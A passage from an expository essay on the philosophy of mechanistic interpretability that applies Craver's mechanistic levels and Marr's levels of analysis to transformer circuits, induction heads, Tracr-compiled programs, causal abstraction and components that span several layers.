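They also offer a theoretical explanation. Units contribute to the residual stream by addition, and the number of possible sets of edges is enormous. Under mild assumptions, including that the model is roughly linear near the relevant inputs, many of these sets must give nearly the same total. The total doesn't have to be exact, since the right name only has to score higher than the wrong one. The closer a network is to an aggregate, the more ways there are to choose a sufficient set of its parts.

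But this doesn't show that each set is a separate mechanism. When Chen and colleagues removed the first set's edges from the model, accuracy fell to 46.2 percent, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 edges remained. The second set couldn't replace the first, either because it depends on the 96 edges they share or because the rest of the model interferes with it.

With only the 11 edges common to all 20 results, the model chose the right name more than 90 percent of the time, and Chen and colleagues found a set of just three edges that gave 86.7 percent accuracy. They argue that even these three are not indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or more, though removing any two reduced it to about 31 percent. When they searched separately on sentences that name Mary first and sentences that name John first, they could find good circuits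 without any of the three.

The three edges run from the input to the first MLP, from there to head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. In the original circuit, this head is a *negative* name mover. A likely explanation is that, with no information about where to attend, the head spreads its attention evenly over the sentence and lowers a name's score each time the name appears. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" ends up with the higher score.

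If so, the three edges solve the task by a method the intact model doesn't rely on, since the intact head does receive information about where to attend. Craver's definition concerns what the model does when nothing is switched off, rather than which parts can do the task with everything else switched off. His working test for relevance, that a part be necessary within some sufficient collection, also needs to be restricted to what the intact model does. Otherwise thousands of edges could pass because each belongs to some device a researcher could build out of GPT-2.

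Fewer circuits also qualify when they have to reproduce more of the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues used another search method, Edge Pruning, with two different goals. When the circuits only had to produce the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4 percent. When they had to match the probabilities that the full model gives to every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 34 percent.

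### Coarse and fine circuits

If heads and neurons belonged to a single hierarchy, we might expect a circuit of neurons to be a more detailed version of a circuit of heads and MLPs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared these two kinds of circuit in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, using six tasks that included addition, finding the indirect object and answering school science questions.

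For each of 1,000 examples of a task, one study estimated the effect of every unit and kept the top 10 percent. The task's circuit consisted of the units kept for at least half the examples. The study tested whether the circuit was consistent, meaning that most of the units kept for one example belonged to it, and whether it was specific, meaning that disabling it damaged its own task more than disabling other tasks' circuits did.

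| | Heads and whole MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's units that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from disabling the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The coarse circuits are consistent but not specific, while the reverse is true of the neuron circuits. A second estimation method gave the same contrast, with extra losses of 5.4 and 26.8 points. Finding the indirect object was an exception, because disabling its neuron circuit did not reduce accuracy. In Gemma 2, Li and Subramani also tried circuits of learned features, which were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

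The coarse circuits overlapped heavily. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 whole MLPs and three attention heads. One of these heads attends mostly to the marker at the beginning of the text, whatever the task. Li and Subramani suggest that the shared MLPs may do general work, such as storing knowledge or converting words into a useful form.

The MLPs can still be components, because Craver's definition allows a component to belong to more than one mechanism. A heart, for example, contributes to both running and digestion. Two tasks can also involve the same MLP but different neurons within it, in which case their mechanistic trees would both include the MLP and divide below it. Disabling the MLP to disrupt one task would also remove what it contributes to the other, which is one reason coarse circuits look unspecific.

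The neuron circuits may be inconsistent for a similar reason. "Answering science questions" covers questions about both magnets and frogs, and there is little reason to expect the same neurons to help with both. Such a task may be too broad to count as one phenomenon at the scale of neurons, even if it counts as one at the scale of MLPs.

When the units were heads and MLPs, the two estimation methods found circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 23 percent on average, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56 percent. The parts that contribute to a task can't depend on the estimation method, so at least one of the methods must be including many units that don't matter or missing many that do. Until researchers can tell which, conclusions about the shape of a mechanism should not rest on one automated search.

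### Can hierarchies cut across one another?

Dewhurst and Isaac argue that even one phenomenon may not have a single hierarchy. They start from the principle that causes operate only within a level, which they take to mean that two things that interact causally must be at the same level.

Their example is the firing of a nerve cell. Cell A makes cell B fire by releasing neurotransmitters across a synapse, so A and B are at the same level. But A and its neighbours also generate an electric field, which can affect B directly (ephaptic coupling). The field acts on B, so they are at the same level. A is one of the parts that produce the field, so it is at a lower level than the field. A is therefore both at B's level and below it.

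Dewhurst and Isaac cite a 2019 experiment in which slow waves of activity crossed a cut in hippocampal tissue, where synapses could not have carried them. Their argument depends on electric fields playing some part in normal brain function, and they acknowledge that neuroscientists still disagree about how much these fields matter in a healthy brain.

Transformers have the same structure. An S-inhibition head in layer 7 influences a name mover head in layer 9, and its output is also part of the residual stream total that the name mover takes as input. By Dewhurst and Isaac's reasoning, the earlier head would be both at the name mover's level and below it, and the same would be true of every pair of connected heads.

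Craver can avoid the contradiction because, under his definition, one thing affecting another doesn't imply that they are at the same level. The earlier head's output is part of the total, and neither head is part of the other. Dewhurst and Isaac object that an ordering based only on composition can't distinguish a mechanism from any other collection of causes and parts. But Craver also requires each part to be relevant to what the whole does, which excludes most collections.

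Their conclusion is more convincing than their example. They conclude that a given phenomenon need not have a unique hierarchy of parts that explains it. The connection between two heads supports this, since it overlaps with both heads and all three help find the name. We can arrange the mechanism as heads with connections between them or as connections that meet in heads, and neither arrangement is a finer division of the other.

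### One true decomposition?

Dewhurst and Isaac also argue that we can't divide a thing into working parts before deciding what it is for. A grandfather clock seems to divide naturally into gears, weights and springs because we think of it as a timekeeper. Someone using it as a doorstop would care about different properties. This strengthens the objection that if functions depend on the investigator's perspective, Craver's levels do too.

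GPT-2's negative name movers fit Craver's answer that perspective only determines what to explain. They lower the score of the correct name, "Mary", so they hinder the model in choosing it, but they are clearly part of the explanation of how confident the model is in "Mary". Their effect on the score is the same whether we want to explain the choice or the confidence.

Williams and colleagues reject what they call the "One True Decomposition". They quote Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, on the aim of "carving neural networks at their joints", and reply that there may be no uniquely correct way to divide a network. For example, a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that extracts features from activations, may find one broad feature or several narrower ones depending on its settings. Williams and colleagues think different divisions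 may suit different purposes, such as controlling a model's output, understanding how it generalises or detecting deception, whereas researchers often take the variation as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features.

They defend this partly by pointing out that mechanisms contain further mechanisms, and that no level is more real than the others. Both points are right, but they support only a mild pluralism. An explanation of a task in terms of heads and an explanation of a head in terms of its internal operations describe different parts of one hierarchy, and each can be complete at its own level. Crossing groups are a stronger reason for pluralism because they don't fit into one hierarchy.

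Pluralism also needs limits. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and by that standard some decompositions are wrong. The apparent division in Makou and colleagues' circuits between mechanisms for copying rare words and mechanisms for copying common words predicted almost nothing about what the circuits could do when tested on other words.

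### Do networks divide into parts at all?

Herbert Simon, whose 1962 article on complexity Potochnik criticises, thought that we can understand complex systems because most of them are "nearly decomposable", meaning that interactions within each part are strong and interactions between parts are weak but not negligible. He imagined a well-insulated building divided into rooms, with thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. The temperature evens out quickly within a room and only slowly between rooms. Over a short time we can ignore the other rooms, and over a longer time we need only their average temperatures.

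A transformer's design does little to keep interactions between its parts weak, because every layer can read what every earlier layer has added to the residual stream. Simon's distinction between the short and the long run is also hard to apply, since each unit acts only once on each token in a forward pass. But training may still make some connections much stronger than others, so whether a network is nearly decomposable has to be tested, and the answer may depend on how finely the network is divided. Li and Subramani's coarse circuits suggest that different tasks are badly entangled, but their neuron circuits for different tasks hardly overlap, except for two sets of questions from the same benchmark.

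In a July 2026 conference talk, *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, Stein presents a dilemma. Several authors have argued that some systems are too structurally complex to decompose, and therefore have no mechanistic explanation. Neural networks seem to be complex in this way. So either networks are simpler than they seem, or mechanistic interpretability doesn't provide mechanistic explanations. Stein argues that the evidence counts against the first option and that some of the field's central examples support the second.

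This challenge applies more strongly to explanations of a whole model than to explanations of a single capacity. A component in Craver's sense has to contribute to a phenomenon, but it doesn't have to be nearly independent of everything else. The synapses between two cells, for example, are useful in explaining memory precisely because the cells are not independent. Some circuits have also passed demanding tests, such as the curve circuit, which a researcher rebuilt by hand from its description. The indirect-object circuit is more doubtful because it recovers most of the behaviour but leaves out the MLPs its heads depend on.

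Nick Cammarata, who helped describe InceptionV1's circuits, now thinks networks are easier to divide than researchers had feared. In his informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that neurons themselves are understandable building blocks. His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, which counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, is that roughly 90 percent have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He also withdraws a famous example, in which he and Olah took InceptionV1 to be spreading its car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. He now says that no later neuron reads the combination.

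If Cammarata is right, the neurons at the ends of the containment tree are more natural units than many researchers had assumed, which would answer part of Stein's challenge. However, knowing what makes a neuron active doesn't tell us which tasks it contributes to or how it works with other neurons. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits also varied greatly from one example to the next. Cammarata presents his view as a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job.

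Two leading interpretability teams have stopped making a complete decomposition their main aim. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic's team followed a year later. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, its main long-term goal had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey also cites practical pressures, including the need to investigate why models misbehave. The change is therefore weak evidence about whether a full hierarchy exists, but better evidence that nobody has yet found a way to map one at the scale of a leading model.

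## How can one algorithm run across several layers?

Researchers can explain a capacity by listing the parts behind it, but also by giving its algorithm, the series of steps that leads from the input to the answer. A transformer's layers also run in series, and sometimes each layer carries out one step of the algorithm, but the steps don't have to line up with the layers.

### Marr's three levels

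David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed in 1982 that we can analyse any system that processes information in three ways. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, summarise them as follows:

- The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be.
- The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures that the system uses to approximate that solution.
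- The implementation level concerns how a physical system realizes those representations and procedures.

One of Marr's examples was a cash register. It does addition, which suits shopping because the total doesn't depend on the order of the items. One algorithm adds the digits from right to left and carries. Either gears or transistors can implement it.

A computation can have more than one algorithm. The exclusive-or network counts the inputs that are 1 and subtracts 2 if both are. A different network with the same number of layers compares the inputs instead:

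g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = g1 + g2

The first unit is active only on the input (1,0), and the second only on (0,1), so y is 1 exactly when the inputs differ. An algorithm can also have more than one implementation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, gives the example of sorting, which a laptop can do by running a Python program and a person can do with a stack of index cards.

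Craver classes Marr's levels as levels of realization, which he distinguishes from levels of mechanisms. Realization relates two descriptions of one whole system. The hardware realizes the algorithm, and in the right context the algorithm realizes the computation. Context matters because the same algorithm can solve different problems. For example, a machine that subtracts 1 from 2 has divided 100 by 10 if its numbers are base-10 logarithms.

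A mechanistic level relates a whole to one of its parts, and h1's activity is one such part in the original exclusive-or network. The algorithm "count the 1s, then subtract 2 if both inputs are 1" describes everything the three units do together, so it is neither a fourth part nor a stage they pass through. In a footnote on Marr's levels, Craver says that the algorithm is neither located within the computation nor a substage of it. For the same reason, he finds it awkward to say that an algorithm causes the computation it realizes.

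We can ask which of a network's layers carry out each step of an algorithm. A network can use several layers for one step or perform several steps in one layer. Some layers, like the one that only copied h1 and h2, may add no step.

All three of Marr's levels apply to the whole forward pass and to any stretch of it that solves a problem of its own, so they don't correspond to early, middle and late layers.

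### Applying Marr to language models

The computational level has been the easiest to apply, because people choose what a language model is trained to do. Ku and colleagues explain that a model trained to predict the next token should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with how common the answer is. When researchers asked GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 percent of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17 percent of the time if it was 29, a number people write less often. The difference in how often people write the two numbers explains the pattern in the errors, but not how the model counts.

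Separating the algorithm from its implementation has proved harder, and two attempts to apply Marr's scheme place the same circuit at different levels. Ku and colleagues place artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level, by analogy with the cells and circuits of a brain. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, argues that the choice of boundary needs a defence. A longer online version places the trained model and its circuits at the algorithmic level and reserves the implementation level for hardware such as processors and memory. On this view, rounding errors belong to implementation because they arise from how a chip stores numbers.

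Much of this disagreement disappears if realization can form a chain, in which each level implements the one above it. The numerical operations of certain attention heads implement a rule such as "repeat whatever followed this word last time", and the transistors in a processor implement those operations with their voltages. Ku and colleagues start the chain one level higher than Angelou does.

Ku and colleagues accept that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and that the algorithms a model learns "aren't obviously localized in any particular location". They also mention two older proposals, by Allen Newell and John Anderson, to divide the algorithmic level into the algorithm and the architecture that runs it. This division suits transformers, since layers would belong to the architecture. *Three levels for large language model cognition* asks whether training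 and running a model need separate analyses, because the procedure that adjusts the weights is also an algorithm. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, contends that we still largely lack a description of language models at the algorithmic level. He thinks that descriptions of a language model as a predictor of sequences, a system of circuits or something like a mind all fail to characterise it, each for a different reason.

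Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, warn against confusing Marr's levels with physical scale or with the amount of detail in a description. For example, an explanation of how a model recalls facts can describe its attention heads and MLPs without mentioning single neurons. This leaves out detail but may still describe the implementation. They also note that neuroscientists have rarely found a one-to-one match between neural circuits and the steps of the algorithms those circuits implement.

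### How a model repeats a phrase

The best-known algorithm that runs across layers completes repeated sequences. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A later appears again, the model raises the score of B as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit that does this as a pair of attention heads in different layers.

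For the token it is working on, an attention head computes a query, which is a vector specifying what to match. For that token and each earlier one, it computes a key, which is the vector to match against, and a value, which is the information to copy. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to the value from the same token.

Suppose the text so far is A B C D A. The process has four steps:

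1. The model converts each token to a vector, so the residual stream at each position contains the identity of the token there.
2. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, and adds the identity of the token it finds there to the stream.
3. In a later layer, a second head computes a query from the current token, A. It computes its keys from what the first head wrote, so the key that matches is the one at the position whose predecessor was A.
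4. The second head copies the identity of the token at that position, B, into the stream at the final position, which raises B's score.

After the second step, the stream contains the following:

| Position | Token | Predecessor, written by the earlier head | Does the predecessor match the final A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 | D | C | no |
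| 5 | A | D | no |

The head turns its matching scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If position 2 scores 5 and the other four positions score 0, position 2 gets a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4), or about 0.97, so nearly everything the head copies comes from B.

The first head must be in an earlier layer than the second, because without its output the second head would have no predecessors to match. Heads in the same layer read the same stream at the same time, so neither can use the other's output. This explains why Olsson and colleagues found these heads in attention-only models with two layers but not in those with one. The two layers don't have to be adjacent, because the residual stream preserves what the first head wrote.

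Researchers call the second head an "induction head", by analogy with inductive reasoning, because B followed A before and so may follow it again. The capacity belongs to the pair, though the name suggests it belongs to the second head alone, because the first head supplies what the second one matches. In Craver's terms, each head's activity is one level below the completion of the phrase, and neither head is at a lower level than the other. One previous-token head may also belong to several pairs, since several induction heads can use its output.

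The name "induction head" can give the impression that these heads carry out the whole algorithm, and ablation can't correct it. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated every induction head in three models that were predicting artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. This is good evidence that induction heads contribute to these predictions, but the result would be the same whether they did the whole job or only its second half.

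### One behaviour, two algorithms

The weights of large models are difficult to analyze, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's score. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on having learned which words usually go together.

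A different algorithm can also produce this behaviour. In models that store each token's position in the residual stream, an earlier head can find the previous A and copy its position, and a later head can then attend to the position after that one. In the first algorithm, the earlier head instead finds each token's predecessor. Both algorithms need two heads in different layers, and the later head meets the definition in both, so a behavioural test of that head can't show which algorithm the model is using. To find out, a researcher has to examine what the earlier head writes, or intervene on it.

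The first algorithm seems to have a fairly simple form in the weights. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies how it develops in a modified two-layer transformer with a minimal task. They proved that training moves the weights through a space of only 19 dimensions, and found that three of these account for the appearance of an induction head. An algorithm that takes two layers can therefore be described more compactly than by listing all the weights in both.

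How much these heads explain is less certain. Olsson and colleagues suggest that they account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to predict later tokens better by using earlier ones. Induction heads appear during training just as this ability improves sharply, and changing the architecture so that they form at a different time also shifts the improvement. Ablation directly supports the hypothesis in small attention-only models, but the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models is mainly correlational. *Making sense of transformer success* (2025) treats the induction head as a mechanistic explanation of in-context learning, but this claim is safer for repeating a sequence than for everything models learn from their context. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) cites later work showing that the hypothesis needs modification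 even for some small models.

### Compiling a program into layers

Researchers have to infer the algorithm that a trained model uses. Tracr avoids this problem by starting with a program and producing a transformer that runs it. The program is written in RASP, a language that *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced. RASP is designed to include only operations that a transformer can perform. Some change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Others select positions and combine their values, as an attention head does.

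Which layers a program needs depends on which of its operations use the results of others. One of Weiss and colleagues' programs counts, for each letter in a string, how many different letters occur equally often. In "aaabbccdef", only "a" occurs three times, so each "a" gets 1. Both "b" and "c" occur twice, so they get 2, and the three letters that occur once get 3. The program has three main operations:

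- Count how often each letter occurs.
- Mark the first occurrence of each letter.
- For each letter, count the marked letters that occur equally often.

The third operation uses the results of the first two, so it must run in a later layer. The first two don't depend on each other, so they can share a layer. Weiss and colleagues report that the program compiles to a transformer with two layers and three heads in total. They also trained a two-layer transformer on this task to produce both the right answers and the program's attention patterns. It reached 99.9 percent accuracy, and its attention patterns resembled the program's. This shows that a transformer can learn the algorithm, but not that it would do so if trained only on the right answers.

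Tracr turns such programs into actual weights. Lindner and colleagues describe six stages:

1. Tracr draws a graph of the program, showing which operations depend on which.
2. It works out what values each operation could produce.
3. It translates each operation separately into attention heads or MLPs.
4. It assigns these to layers, keeping dependent operations in order and combining those that can run in parallel.
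5. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, which nothing else may use.
6. It assembles the weight matrices.

The algorithm doesn't fully determine what Tracr does at the fourth stage. For example, one short program calculates, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't, then averages the marks up to each position. Tracr puts the marking in the MLP of layer 1 and the averaging in an attention head in layer 2. The attention in layer 1 and the MLP in layer 2 do nothing, and are there only because every layer must have both.

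The marking has to happen in an earlier layer than the averaging, but the two layers don't have to be adjacent. In a 12-layer model, a programmer could put the marking in the MLP of any layer except the last and the averaging in the attention of any later layer, which gives 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 arrangements. All of them run the same algorithm, and they all work because the marks stay in the residual stream until the averaging head reads them. In each, the marking and the averaging are one level below the whole calculation. Calling the averaging "a layer 2 operation" would therefore be misleading, because its position isn't part of what it does.

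Operations and layers also don't always match one to one. Tracr combines consecutive operations on single tokens into one, so a single MLP may carry out several lines of a program. But in its sorting program, one operation counts how many tokens are less than or equal to each token, using both an attention head and an MLP. A head in the next layer then moves each token to the position that the count gives.

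The sorting model also shows that the same steps can use different representations. Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix to compress the model's residual stream into fewer dimensions without changing its other weights. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The compressed model seems to represent a token's destination with one number, while the original uses a separate entry for each possible position.

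Whether the two models run the same algorithm depends on how finely we describe it. Both work out each token's destination and then move the token there. But they use different representations, which are part of Marr's algorithmic level. Lindner and colleagues regard this change in representations as a setback for using compressed models as test cases, since the compiler's labels no longer describe them exactly. Compiled models are also much simpler than language models, which nobody is likely to write as RASP programs.

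### When does a network run an algorithm?

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical test of whether a proposed algorithm describes what a trained network does. It treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models, each a set of variables with rules that determine their values. The network's variables are its activations, and there may be millions of these, while the algorithm may have only a few variables.

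A causal abstraction maps groups of network variables to algorithm variables. For each variable X in the algorithm, the map specifies two things: a group of network variables, Π(X), and a function, π(X), which converts the values in that group to a value of X. The groups don't overlap, and some network variables may belong to none of them. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if interventions on the two agree. In symbols,

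τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

where L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

The usual method is an interchange intervention. A researcher takes the values in a group from a run on one input, the source, and inserts them into a run on another, the base. This is patching with a stricter standard, because the algorithm must predict the exact output.

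Take an algorithm that adds three numbers in two steps:

S = a + b

Y = S + c

Suppose layer 1 of a network writes u = a into the residual stream, layer 2 writes v = b, and a final step outputs u + v + c. We map S to u and v as a group and compute its value as u + v. The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network outputs 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6).

| What the researcher takes from the source | Output of the network | What swapping S predicts |
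|---|---|---|
| u and v | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| u alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | 12 |
| v alone | 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 | 12 |

Swapping u and v together has exactly the same effect as swapping S. Swapping u alone doesn't, because it combines the source's a with the base's b, giving S a value of 6, which S has on neither input. Layers 1 and 2 therefore realize S jointly, and searching one layer at a time would not find it.

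Realization and mechanistic levels both apply here. The joint activity of writing u and v realizes S, so these are two descriptions of the same thing. Writing u and writing v are each only part of that activity, so both are at a lower level than it, even though v is written one layer after u.

Geiger and colleagues show that an abstraction of this kind combines three simpler operations, all used in the example. The first leaves out variables, such as activations unrelated to the sum. The second merges variables, as when we treat u and v as one. The third merges values, so u = 4 with v = 5 and u = 0 with v = 9 both count as S = 9, and either pair gives an output of 12 when c is 3.

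Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers often report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps for which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's prediction. In the example, the accuracy is 100 percent if S maps to u and v together. If we map S to u alone, the prediction is right only when the base and the source have the same b, which happens one time in ten for digits chosen at random.

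Groups of whole activations are not always enough, because a network may spread two variables over the same neurons. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to such cases. A researcher translates the activations into new coordinates, swaps one coordinate, leaves the others unchanged and translates back. A serious problem is that the results depend on which translations are allowed.

### Several algorithms can fit

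The network that adds three numbers also fits a different algorithm:

T = b + c

Y = a + T

We map T to v and the copy of c that the final step reads. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9), swapping T in the algorithm should give 1 + 14 = 15. Swapping v and that copy of c in the network gives 1 + 5 + 9 = 15, so this algorithm also passes, even though it adds the numbers in a different order.

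Neither result is a mistake, because the final step adds all three numbers at once, in no particular order. A different network could fix the order. If layer 2 wrote the total a + b, and the final step read only that total and c, no separate b would remain after layer 2 for a researcher to combine with c.

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that this ambiguity is common even in very small networks. They trained networks on simple logical functions and searched exhaustively for explanations that met the usual standards. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting with candidate algorithms and looking for them in the network didn't resolve the ambiguity, since several algorithms could fit the same network and each could fit in several places within it.

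Méloux and colleagues consider one reply, that an explanation may not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Craver's view of realization supports a version of this reply. However we describe a process, only one set of its parts contributes to a given phenomenon, but we can correctly describe the process as a whole in several ways. The algorithms with S and T are compatible because the predictions of each concern only its own intermediate variable.

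This reply doesn't cover every case. The two algorithms for repeating a phrase differ on what the earlier head writes, so at most one can be right about a given pair of heads. If both pass a researcher's tests, the researcher needs further tests. Uniqueness may also matter for safety. If two algorithms both fit a model but only one includes checking a fact before stating it, someone who wants to know whether the model does this check would learn little from them.

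### When the map does the work

Suppose we replace the final step of the adding network with a table that lists an answer for every combination of u, v and c. The network no longer adds anything, but the swap still works because the table's entry for (4, 5, 3) is 12. The sum a + b appears only in the function we use to translate u and v into S.

This is harmless if we claim only that u and v together encode the value of S, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network calculates S by adding. If researchers may use any translation, however complicated, the translation can perform much more of the algorithm than one addition.

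In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm, so we learn nothing about a network from its passing the test. They also trained flexible maps on language models with random weights. These models can't find the indirect object in a sentence, but the maps still made them appear to run an algorithm for finding it.

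One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, which multiply activations by fixed numbers and add the results. This would exclude an algorithm that computes 2 to the power of a + b and then takes the logarithm, which fits the adding network if we allow any map. But it wouldn't exclude the table, since u + v is linear. The restriction also assumes that networks store information linearly. If a network stores a variable in a more complicated way, a linear map will miss it, and a map flexible enough to find it may also find things that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance these two risks.

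Researchers can at least check how much of a map's success comes from the map itself rather than from the network. They can fit the map on some inputs and test it on others, which should expose a map that has only memorised the right answers. They can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained network. If that map does equally well, success on the trained network is not evidence that the network learned an algorithm.

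Another approach is to require more evidence than agreement between interventions. Vilas and colleagues complain that researchers often locate a part that affects the output without saying what operation it performs. They recommend breaking an algorithm into basic operations that the network could plausibly perform, and studying the algorithm and its implementation together, using findings about each to constrain hypotheses about the other. In the example, researchers would examine the final step to see whether it performs addition or looks up the answer.

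Researchers can use Tracr to check methods for matching programs to models, because they know which program a compiled model runs. If a program with quite different steps fits a compiled sorting model as well as the real program does, the method's maps are probably too flexible. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled models only as a minimum standard, because a method that works when each variable has its own directions in the residual stream may still fail on a trained model where variables share them.

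## Can a single component be spread over several layers?

In the network that added three numbers, layers 1 and 2 together implemented one variable of an algorithm. A variable belongs to a description of the network, but a single working part of a mechanism might also be spread over several layers. This is possible in transformers because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so several layers can build up one signal together.

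### Four layers and a threshold

Suppose a transformer recognises the names of French cities. When the current token is such a name, each of four consecutive layers adds 0.25 to the residual stream along the same direction. The total is 1, and a unit in a later layer fires whenever the total exceeds 0.8. Removing any one of the four additions lowers the total to 0.75, so the unit does not fire.

The total is an aggregate, since the order of the additions doesn't matter and removing one only makes the total smaller. The unit's response is not an aggregate, because a drop in the total from 1 to 0.75 switches it off. How much layer 3 contributes therefore depends on what we measure. It supplies a quarter of the signal, but removing its addition eliminates the entire response. The same is true of the other three layers, so if we used ablation to assign each layer a share of the response, the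 shares would add up to 400 percent. With a threshold of 0.7, the shares would add up to zero, because the unit would still fire after any single removal, although removing two additions would stop it from firing.

Craver's definition allows a single component to span four layers, as it does here. Building up the signal is part of recognising the city and contributes to it, so it is one level below the recognition. Each layer's addition is one level below that. We could leave out the intermediate level and list the four additions as separate components, but we would then miss that the unit responds only to their total.

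The four additions might also depend on one another. Suppose that only the first layer recognises the name, and that each later layer adds its 0.25 only if the total has reached what the earlier layers normally supply. When nobody intervenes, this chained network has exactly the same totals as the first one after every layer. They differ when a researcher removes one addition and lets the later layers respond:

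| Addition removed | Final total if the layers are independent | Final total if they form a chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| First | 0.75 | 0 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The unit fires only in the top row in both networks, so a researcher has to measure the total itself to tell them apart. In both networks, building the signal is a component spread over four layers, but in the chained network it is also a small mechanism with four stages, each of which causes the next.

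### Facts in several MLPs

This problem came up early in research on where language models store facts. In their 2022 paper on GPT, Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and then restored the original activations a few at a time. Restoring the outputs of middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject did much to bring back the right answer. They could also change a fact by editing the weights of one MLP. In a follow-up, some of the same researchers changed thousands of facts at once by spreading each change over several consecutive MLPs, each of which supplied part of the new signal. This is close to the example of the four layers. It shows that several layers can share the work of supplying a fact, but not that training divided the work in this way, or at all.

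In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how an 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65 percent confidence. Like Neel Nanda and colleagues in an earlier study, they found a complicated set of contributions at the token "Jordan". A feature in layer 1 already identified the pair "Michael Jordan". Other features responded to the name "Michael" or to other celebrities, and some responded both to Jordan and to unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues put all these features into one group by hand because the features played a similar role in this prompt.

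Disabling the group had a large effect on the score for "basketball" but a much smaller one on a second group, which responded to the word "sport". This is good evidence that the model uses two parallel routes, one from the person and one from the sport. It is weaker evidence that the first group is a single component, because disabling several separate components at once could have the same effect.

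### One feature in many layers

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, gave a general reason to expect components that span layers. In superposition, features share neurons, and in cross-layer superposition the neurons that represent one feature are in different layers. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, two consecutive layers are almost like parallel branches, except that the earlier one can influence the later. A model with more layers than a calculation has steps may well split one step between two layers.

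To look for such features, Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders. A sparse autoencoder learns features from the activations at one layer, whereas a crosscoder learns them from many layers at once. If h(l) is the residual stream vector after layer l, the basic version calculates the activations of all its features as

f = ReLU(E(1)·h(1) + E(2)·h(2) + … + E(L)·h(L) + b)

and then reconstructs every layer from the same list:

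ĥ(l) = D(l)·f + c(l)

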